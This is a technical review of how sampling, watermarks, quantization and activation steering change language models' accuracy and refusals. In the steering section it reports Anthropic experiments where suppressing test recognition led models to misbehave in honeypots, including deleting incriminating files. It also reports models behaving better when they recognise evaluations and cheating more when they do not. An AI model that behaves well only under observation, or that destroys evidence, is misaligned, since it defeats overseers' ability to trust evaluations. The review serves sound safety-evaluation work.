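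The losses under the distortion-free schemes are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues say they calibrated each watermark's strength to reach the same detection rates. With a green list, this means changing the bias. Standard Gumbel-max has no strength setting, so its detectability depends on the entropy and length of the text. They don't specify what they changed for Gumbel-max, SynthID or TextSeal. If they used biased versions, such as SynthID with more than two candidates per match, the losses don't apply to the distortion-free forms. If they raised the temperature, that alone could have caused errors. They say they used the same sampling settings for each marked answer and its unmarked counterpart, which would remove the temperature problem, but their list of settings includes an exception for experiments that vary strength or detectability.

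The TextSeal results suggest some such difference. At 90% detection, 77 answers changed from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right. Any two random samples disagree on some questions, but under a distortion-free mark the two counts should be about equal. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. A fixed key could cause an imbalance if many answers shared the same short contexts, though the variety of passages makes this less likely. Testing several keys and adding a control with two unmarked samples per question would help settle the matter.

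At 50% detection, the distortion-free schemes lost 0.5 to 0.7 points, or five to seven questions in 1,000, which could well be chance. In the medical study, Phi-4 with two-candidate SynthID also lost almost no accuracy, at 48% detection. The conflict with the reassuring evidence is therefore smaller than the headline results suggest. Distortion-free watermarks at their ordinary strength seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, but they are often hard to detect in short, predictable text. Serious harm appears when operators require detection of almost every such text, and accuracy scores alone may not reveal it.

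### Marking only the final answer

A reasoning model usually hides its working from the user, so an operator can leave the working unmarked. Rieff and colleagues compared the two arrangements in four reasoning models, using the green list on the licensing-exam questions. With a bias of 5, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy, no mark | Answer marked | Everything marked | Change in length, answer marked | Change in length, everything marked |
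|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.2% | 58.9% | 57.2% | −2% | +69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 82.1% | +1% | +56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 92.3% | 90.8% | 89.8% | +1% | +45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 94.6% | 94.1% | 77.1% | +4% | +36% |

When the watermark covered both the reasoning and the answer, the models kept returning to points they had already settled. One repeatedly checked whether a patient's calcium was normal after establishing that it was. This fits the finding that words such as "wait" tend to appear where a model is least certain of the next token, since a green list can easily make them more likely there. The judge also rated the watermarked reasoning as less efficient and its terms as less precise. When only the answer was watermarked, the reasoning was as good as it was with no watermark.

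Watermarking everything Qwen3.5-27B wrote lowered its accuracy by 17.5 points at a bias of 5, but by only 0.6 points at a bias of 3. Longer reasoning may have contributed to the larger fall, since the models had a limit of 10,000 tokens, but a bias of 5 can also override tokens the model was nearly certain of. At that bias, the detector caught between 92% and 99% of texts when only the answer was watermarked, and 99% or more when everything was, partly because the watermarked text was longer.

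Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer*, designed a scheme called ReasonMark around the same separation. The model reasons without a mark. The software then picks out the tokens that mattered most in the reasoning and reduces them to a vector that represents their main shared direction of meaning. While the model writes the answer, a green token gets a larger bias the closer its meaning lies to this vector. The mark thus favours words that fit the reasoning. With Qwen3-32B, the results were:

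| Scheme | AIME | GSM8K | Detection score on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 70.0% | 94.0% | – |
| ReasonMark | 69.9% | 94.0% | 99.95% |
| Green list | 69.2% | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| SynthID | 52.3% | 90.5% | 83.1% |

The detection score is the chance that the detector ranks a watermarked text above an unmarked one. A reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed almost the same pattern, scoring 71.3% on AIME with ReasonMark and 71.5% without a watermark.

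ReasonMark preserves accuracy in these tests, and the ordinary green list does nearly as well. A single AIME problem is worth more than three percentage points on one year's test, so a lead of 0.6 points is weak evidence that ReasonMark is better. SynthID's loss of almost 18 points is much larger than one problem's worth. But it conflicts with the medical results for two-candidate SynthID and with what a distortion-free scheme should do on average, so it may reflect a biased setting or an unlucky key rather than SynthID in general. On a German–English translation test, ReasonMark scored 9.9 and the unmarked model scored 7.9, so the bias towards certain meanings evidently changes what the model writes, in this case for the better.

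A developer that leaves the reasoning unmarked cannot use a watermark to show that a competitor trained a model on it. Sander and colleagues trained a small model on marked reasoning from a larger one and could detect the mark in the small model's predictions. With equal numbers of solutions, the small model scored 81.0% on GSM8K after training on reasoning marked with TextSeal and 78.8% after training on unmarked reasoning. The distortion-free mark therefore did not make the reasoning worse for training, although nobody audited the reasoning for the kinds of faults that appeared in the medical study.

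## Steering a model's internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's computation before it produces the logits, whereas masks and watermarks change the logits afterwards. While the model processes the text, the operator adds a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal state to push the output towards or away from a concept such as honesty or fiction. The operator can choose a different strength for each request. Developers use steering to control a model's behaviour and to check whether a model behaves well in a safety test because it has recognised the test.

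### Building a vector and adding it

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation, which each layer updates in turn. To make the simplest kind of steering vector, researchers run the model on two contrasting groups of texts, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one group's average from the other's. A single pair of texts can be enough. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a vector made from "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

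A second source of steering vectors is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Each feature has a direction that the operator can add to the model's activations. This requires no contrasting texts, but researchers have to infer what a feature means from the passages that activate it. Other methods train the vector directly, for instance by rewarding text that expresses the concept.

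If *h* is a token's activation, *d* the steering vector and λ the strength coefficient, the steered activation is

$$ h' = h + \lambda d $$

Operators often add the vector at one layer and at every token. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mostly used layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one.

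Suppose a model's activations along some direction average 2 for texts about real events and 6 for fictional ones. Steering with a strength of 1 adds the difference, 4, which moves a typical "real" activation to where "fictional" ones usually lie. A strength of 3 adds 12 and moves it to 14, a value the model's activations may never have reached during training. A strength of −1 subtracts 4, which moves 6 to 2 but also moves 2 to −2, so it shifts activations for texts that needed no correction.

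### Why steering can change what a model works out

Adding the steering vector after the last layer is almost the same as changing the logits directly. Apart from a final rescaling step, each token's logit rises or falls by a fixed amount times the steering strength λ, as it would with a green list that never changes. Doubling λ squares the factor by which a token's weight changes, for instance from 7.4 to about 55.

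A vector added at an earlier layer passes through all the remaining layers, which may respond to it in complicated ways. Later tokens also draw on the altered activations of earlier ones, so steering the tokens of a question can change how the model interprets the question before it starts to answer. Since steering gives no token a probability of zero, a sampler could in principle imitate steering by adding the right number to every logit at every step, but finding those numbers would mean running the steered model.

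*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering to reduce language models' tendency to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. The steering moves the model's activations towards the argument's logical form. On a score that penalises this bias, Gemma 2 9B reached 98.3 in English with steering, 98.8 with fine-tuning and 69.9 when prompted to reason step by step. The same steering sharply lowered performance on factual questions, because it suppressed the content that those questions depend on.

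### The usable range

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) did much to establish the idea that steering has a usable range. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU hardly changed. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and the model sometimes became unusable. All 29 features had about the same range, which surprised the researchers. They estimated accuracy from ten samples per question, so they could have missed small losses inside the range.

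A month later, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported that steering Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The steered model also refused more harmless requests, but it never refused a benchmark question, so refusals did not explain the lower scores.

The limits of −5 and 5 don't carry over to other studies, because the effect of a given strength depends on the length of the vector, the layer and the method. In *Abstract Activation Spaces*, text remained fluent at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 and got much worse at 0.8 and above. Yang and colleagues tried strengths between 0.2 and 5 for most methods, and between 10 and 1,100 for one.

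The decline at high strength recurs in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), which found that MMLU accuracy fell as steering towards the concept "evil" grew stronger. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that training confines activations to a typical region, and that later layers handle an activation less well the further steering pushes it outside that region. The paper assumes this without proving it, but it fits the invented example, where a strength of 3 pushes the activation beyond that of any ordinary text.

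At practical strengths, some steering methods reduce a model's capabilities much more than others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three methods for making models more honest or compassionate. The best, StMP, kept MMLU accuracy within about 3 points of the unsteered model. When steering for honesty, StTP intervenes only on tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary between honest and dishonest text. In Llama 3.3 70B, neutral tokens also fell on that side, so StTP altered harmless text and MMLU accuracy dropped 16 points. It did little damage when steering for compassion. SwFC lowered scores on all three of the paper's benchmarks at its working strengths, and performance collapsed at higher ones.

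*Angular Steering* (2025) tries to avoid overshooting by rotating the activation instead of adding to it, which leaves its length unchanged. Benchmark accuracy mostly held up over the full circle of angles and in many cases rose slightly. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which scored lower on every benchmark between 160° and 280°. The proposed explanation is that another concept dominated that part of the circle, which may happen more easily in small models.

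MMLU is a limited measure of the damage. Yang and colleagues, for example, read the answers to multiple-choice questions directly from the logits, so the model wrote no reasoning. They also took their mathematics problems from the easiest level of the benchmark. A loss too small to notice on such tests could still compound over thousands of tokens of reasoning, and none of these studies measures this effect in a current reasoning model.

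### Other prompts and other behaviours

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 500 concepts. They plotted how clearly each method brought out a concept against an average of eleven side effects, covering fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No activation method brought out the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. This held in more than 99% of a million random weightings of the side effects, and in about 90% when the weights favoured only a few of them.

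The task partly explains the side effects. The training examples and the steering prompts both called for the concept even where it didn't fit the question, so some loss of relevance was part of the target. The comparison between prompting and steering is still fair because both had the same target, but it covers two small models from 2024, and larger models might tolerate steering better.

To test whether steering works on unfamiliar prompts, Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts and then used the same strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A language model scored the concept and the relevance of each answer from 0 to 2. These are the changes from the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model:

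| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR (trained vectors at every layer) | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer (a network writes the vector) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| FLAS (a network moves the activation in steps) | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

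With most methods, steering produced the concept equally well in the other languages, but the answers were less relevant to the question. An operator who checked only whether the concept appeared would conclude that the steering had transferred. FLAS instead lost more than half of its intended effect.

Steering also has unintended effects. In Anthropic's 2024 study, strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the model's answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by 3.9%. A feature is named for the texts that activate it, so its name may be a poor guide to the effects of steering with it.

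Overlap between directions would produce such effects. If two concept directions of equal length have a cosine of 0.3, moving 10 units along one also moves the activation 3 units along the other. If overlap is the cause, reversing the vector should reverse the side effect, whereas general damage should appear with either sign. Yang and colleagues found signs of overlap at low strengths, where steering sometimes improved unrelated scores and reversing the direction removed or reversed the gain.

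Steering can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when its general ability looks intact. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by less than 5%, but made jailbreaks succeed more often. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), steering towards peaceful or relaxed states made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

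### Suppressing the signs of a recognised test

If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its test results will understate the risk in ordinary use. Evaluators can discard runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test, but it may recognise one without mentioning it. Evaluators can use steering to examine this case. They find vectors associated with recognising a test, subtract them from the model's activations, and compare its behaviour with and without the subtraction.

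Before steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for hidden recognition by combining the logits of two models:

$$ z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \beta\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}}) $$

This exaggerates whatever the new model does more often than the old one. If the new model opens by calling the scenario a test 10% of the time and the old model does so 1% of the time, the amplified model with β at 1 would do so about 55% of the time. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 alone had not mentioned one. Features for fake and fictional content had also become more active on such scenarios during training.

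Anthropic then suppressed 14 vectors, one at a time: ten features from a sparse autoencoder and four differences between contrasting prompts. The main test used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios in which the model has an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. Two other sets tested research sabotage and financial crime:

| Test | Unsteered runs that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
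|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Every vector made the model mention tests less often in the honeypots, but only some of them led to misaligned actions. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files before a compliance scan. With one vector suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them. The unsteered model's answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognising a test can influence a model's behaviour without appearing in the text.

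The research-sabotage result is weak, because a few per cent of 50 runs is one or a few runs. The honeypot result is stronger, but Anthropic obtained it at temperature 0, so each percentage is a share of prompts, with one greedy answer per prompt. Greedy decoding can miss rare actions, so steering may have made a rare action the most likely one rather than created a new tendency. Sampling the unsteered model many times on the same prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

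In longer audits, where another model played the user over several turns, suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests mainly made it more likely to comply with harmful instructions. It seldom pursued harmful goals of its own. Suppression had a stronger effect on an earlier version from the same training run. On the honeypots, that version sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, but the final version never did. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good results were partly, but not entirely, due to its recognising tests.

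Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview were similar. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of that model's system card, steering the model against recognizing tests and monitoring made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models had, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

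The newest system card gives less information about those effects, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that recognising a test had shaped a choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Repeating the audits with recognition suppressed would provide that estimate.

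An experiment without steering suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Adding such a line can also only inform a model of a test, not remove a suspicion the model already has.

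### Whether the steered model is still the same model

One objection to these experiments is that nobody will deploy the steered model. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it is a different model, because steering changes the function that computes the logits. If a steered model deletes files, that might therefore show only that adding large numbers to the original model's activations damages it.

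The usual reply is to use random vectors as a control. Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 along ten randomly chosen features, scaled to the same length as the test-related ones. The random features reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions in the honeypots. If any disturbance of that size caused misbehaviour, at least some of the random features should have caused it too. For their control, Yang and colleagues instead shuffle the labels of the contrasting texts before taking the difference of means, which keeps the texts but removes the concept.

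The controls make general damage a less likely explanation but don't exclude it. A vector no different from the ten random vectors would still beat them all by chance about one time in eleven, so the evidence depends on several vectors having an effect. Anthropic also matched the random features only to the other autoencoder features. It did not standardise the lengths of the four vectors from contrasting prompts, one of which produced the file-deletion example.

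Two vectors of equal length can also impair a model by different amounts. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled, but a model can write fluently and still reason less carefully. In the file-deletion example, the steered model did not reason about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have degraded its reasoning. This is a realistic possibility, since the relaxed-state vectors in Mythos Preview increased destructive actions by reducing deliberation. A more demanding control would use unrelated vectors that reduce deliberation, or accuracy on ordinary tasks, by the same amount as the test-related vectors.

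A steering vector may also represent more than the concept it is named after. If the direction for "this is a test" overlaps with one for ethical behaviour, suppressing the first also weakens the second. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrasting prompts it used to build the vector mention neither good nor bad conduct, but it cannot rule it out.

These experiments make it likely that recognising tests contributed to Sonnet 4.5's clean record on the honeypots, but the 8–9% rate under steering is not an estimate of how often the released model would misbehave. The true rate could be lower if steering also damaged the model in other ways, or higher if the vectors suppressed only part of its recognition of tests.

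The objection no longer holds when the released system is itself steered. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to limit the model's help with frontier AI development in a narrow set of cases, without telling users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that the possible methods included steering vectors. Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours after strong criticism, and now visibly routes affected requests to a weaker model. Under the original plan, a test of the unsteered model would have overstated what affected users could get from the released system.

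## Whether refusals measured under one setting hold under another

A released system more often differs from the one that evaluators tested in temperature, numerical precision or watermarking than in steering, which is unusual. The weights are the same in these more common cases. Evaluators commonly send each harmful prompt to a model once and report the share it refuses. Whether refusals hold after a change of settings depends on whether one measures the average over all prompts, the outcome on each prompt, or failures that happen once in thousands of attempts.

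### The average, the single prompt and the tail

In a made-up example, a model under greedy decoding complies with 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts and refuses the rest. At a temperature of 1, it complies with those 50 half the time and with 250 of the others 10% of the time. The expected number of harmful answers is 25 + 25, so the average compliance rate is still 5%, but whether the model refuses now depends on chance for 300 prompts.

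The flip rate captures this second effect. It is the share of prompts on which the judged decision changes between samples or settings. If a model complies with a prompt with probability *s*, the chance that *m* samples include both a refusal and a harmful answer is

$$ 1-s^m-(1-s)^m $$

With five samples per prompt, the expected flip rate in the example is about 15%. With 100 samples from the same model, it is almost 30%, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of samples are not comparable. We also cannot tell from the average or the flip rate whether the model would never comply with the remaining 700 prompts or would comply once in 10,000 attempts.

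### Refusals at four temperatures

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from two standard benchmarks. Each model answered every prompt under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five random seeds, without truncation. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. These are the shares of prompts whose label changed between the five seeds at one temperature:

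| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The average rate of full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%, and the study's totals imply about 7% at the other three temperatures. Larsen suggests that text sampled at a temperature of 1 is less coherent and so less often amounts to a real answer. That may be only part of the reason, because Llama 3.1 8B still solved 75% of GSM8K problems at that temperature without truncation. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that the higher temperature made the models safer, even though the models' decisions on individual prompts had become less predictable.

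Other models show a different trend in the average. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Llama-based models always had a higher average harmfulness score at 0.7, while Mistral-based models showed no discernible effect. Evaluators therefore can't use one general rule to correct refusal rates for temperature.

The flips were concentrated in certain kinds of request. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Copyright requests made up most of the unstable prompts, so the same model would have a much lower flip rate on a test with fewer copyright requests.

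Larsen also measured how often a single response's label matched the majority label of five responses at the same temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two matched for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A greedy refusal test is therefore highly repeatable, but its result may not hold at other temperatures. The label changed between greedy runs for only 5.1% of this model's prompts, but it changed at least once across all 20 settings for 27.3%.

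### How much of the instability comes from the judge

Over all 20 settings, the flip rate averaged 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals. So on 13.5% of prompts, more than half of those that flipped, the model only moved between refusing and answering in part, and judges often disagree on that distinction.

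A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the responses of two of the models. It agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.62 out of 1. The corrected figure is more informative because most of the agreement came from obvious refusals. Of the 2,915 responses that Claude labelled as full compliance, the Llama judge agreed on 1,417 and labelled 940 as refusals. The compliance rate is 8.3% by Claude's labels and 5.6% by the Llama judge's, so switching judges could easily hide or mimic the effect of a change in temperature.

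When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This drop does not measure the judges' errors, because discarding disputed responses may also remove real changes in the models' behaviour, and both judges may make some of the same mistakes.

The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same text differently each time. When all five greedy responses to a prompt were identical, the judge still gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 Llama prompts and 9 of 154 Qwen2.5 prompts. If the Qwen2.5 share applied to all 876 prompts, the judge alone would account for about 51 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. For Llama, the judge's inconsistency seems far too small to explain a rise from 5.1% to 23.6%. The increase in instability with temperature is well supported, at least for Llama, but the flip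 rates at temperature 0 reflect both the judge's inconsistency and the rounding differences that affect greedy decoding.

### Temperature and numerical precision together

Companies often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, then sample from it at a temperature above zero. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, asked whether a model that refuses reliably at 16-bit precision under greedy decoding still does so after both changes. They tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1, which gave 161 configurations and about 322,000 responses. A group of six models judged the responses.

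Compression to four bits left the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that succeed) the same or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at the outset, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature had more effect on individual decisions. Among vulnerable models, the flip rate reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even where the average changed only modestly. As in the invented example, new failures on some prompts offset new refusals on others.

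The joint effect of the two changes was generally no larger than the sum of their separate effects, so an evaluator who measured each separately would seldom underestimate their combined effect by much. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard compression can be reasonable for strongly aligned models, but safety claims at higher temperatures should include the stability over several samples.

Their result covers compressed weights, but many serving programs also compress the cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou measured refusals in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. With a compressed cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the loss. The precision at which refusals collapsed differed by up to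 four bits between model families. An operator therefore has to test refusals at the cache and weight precision the product will use.

### Refusals under a watermark

Watermarks can make a model refuse more or less often. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) applied green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks to several open models at a temperature of 1. They counted unsafe answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

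| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | +14.2% with the green list, +43.5% with Gumbel-max | fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | −7.0% with the green list, −9.1% with Gumbel-max | +1.2% and +3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | about the same | more |

The watermarked Phi-3 Mini would seem safer in a test with only harmful prompts. But it also refused more harmless prompts, which shows that it had become more likely to refuse in general and no better at recognising danger.

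A green list changes the model's probabilities, so a shift in refusals is expected. The Gumbel-max results are harder to explain because that scheme is distortion-free. The probability of a refusal is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that refuse, so its average over all secret keys must stay the same, apart from the effects of repeated contexts. Verma and colleagues propose that the scheme restricts the randomness of sampling and so alters the text it produces. This can change the result under one key, but not the average over many keys.

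However, a single key could produce a very large shift. The last few tokens before an answer may be the same formatting marks in every chat, in which case every prompt gets the same random numbers for the first word of the answer. Suppose that word starts either a refusal, with probability *p*, or an answer. The key in effect sets one threshold between 0 and 1, and the model refuses every prompt whose *p* exceeds it. If *p* is 30% for each of 1,000 harmless prompts, ordinary sampling leads to about 300 refusals. Under Gumbel-max, the model refuses all 1,000 prompts with 30% of keys and none with the other 70%.

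If this is the cause, the shifts would average out over repeated experiments with many keys. A company that uses one key for years would still have the problem, but could avoid it by leaving the first few tokens unmarked or by checking refusals before adopting a key. Verma and colleagues also report that stronger watermarks do more damage under both schemes. For Gumbel-max, they varied the strength through the temperature, which affects behaviour by itself, so that comparison does not isolate the watermark's effect.

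As a remedy, they generated several watermarked answers and kept the one a separate scoring model rated highest. Two to four answers largely restored safety, truthfulness and helpfulness to the level of the unmarked model. Plain Gumbel-max would have repeated the same answer, so they had to add randomness, which removed the distortion-free guarantee. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the best of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above a single answer and the best of four is 1.03 above, with each further answer adding less.

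The comparison is biased towards choosing among several answers, because the unmarked model got only one attempt and would also have improved with four. Choosing among answers can thus offset the harm a watermark does, but it doesn't remove the cause, and generation takes two to four times as much computation.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, independently each time. By the pass@k formula, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 500 tests is about 5%, so about 19 out of 20 evaluators would see none. In a million uses, the expected number is 100. If an evaluator sees no harmful answers in 500 tests, that rules out only rates above about 0.6% at 95% confidence, and a rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 harmful answers in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a harmful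 answer.

Changes in decoding can affect this tail much more than the average. Take a case where one choice between two tokens determines whether the answer is harmful. Temperature raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power of 1/*T*, with these results:

| Chance of a harmful answer at *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (a borderline prompt) | 31% | 36% | 40% | 42% |
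| 1 in 10,000, as failures per million uses | 0.01 | 1.9 | 100 | about 840 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 adds two percentage points for the borderline prompt and makes the rare failure eight times as common. Truncation has an even larger effect, since min-p at 0.05 removes the rare token at all four temperatures and reduces the failures to zero. An estimate of how often rare failures occur under one sampler can therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude for another, even when the average refusal rate is similar under both.

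Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the tail directly. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. These are the shares of requests that received at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
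| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B look about equally safe, since one answered just two more of the 313 requests harmfully than the other. After 10,000 samples, Llama had answered almost three times as many requests harmfully as Phi-4.

With this many samples, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests. For OLMo, only 17.9% of requests were flagged, so if the judge's false-alarm rate were the same for every request, it could be at most about two in 100,000 for that model. Other models' refusals may be harder to classify, so this limit may not apply to Llama.

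Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes too much compute for routine use. Angell and colleagues use fewer samples by applying importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw answers from an altered model that produces harmful ones more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely under the altered model counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The weights depend on the original model's token probabilities, so each estimate applies to only one sampler. It also applies to only one wording of a request, because even harmless rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

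### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Importance sampling estimates the risk for a prompt the evaluator already has. A released model will receive many other prompts, and a few may be much riskier than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from these rare prompts with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use similar reasoning to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

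They first measure each prompt's probability *p* of producing the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

$$ \psi = -\ln(-\ln p) $$

The score rises with *p*. For the highest-scoring prompts, theory predicts a roughly straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it:

$$ \ln \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b $$

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

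For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails once in 10,000 attempts and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 1,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter. A straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts, to −2.25 and then about −1.69. The forecast failure rates are therefore 0.56% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

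To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all sizes. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. For the average error to be 1.7, the 28% of forecasts that weren't within a factor of ten must have missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000.

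The direction of the errors was more reassuring, since the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is extremely small. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for useful harmful content. The average error in that test was 0.17 on the same scale, or a factor of about 1.5.

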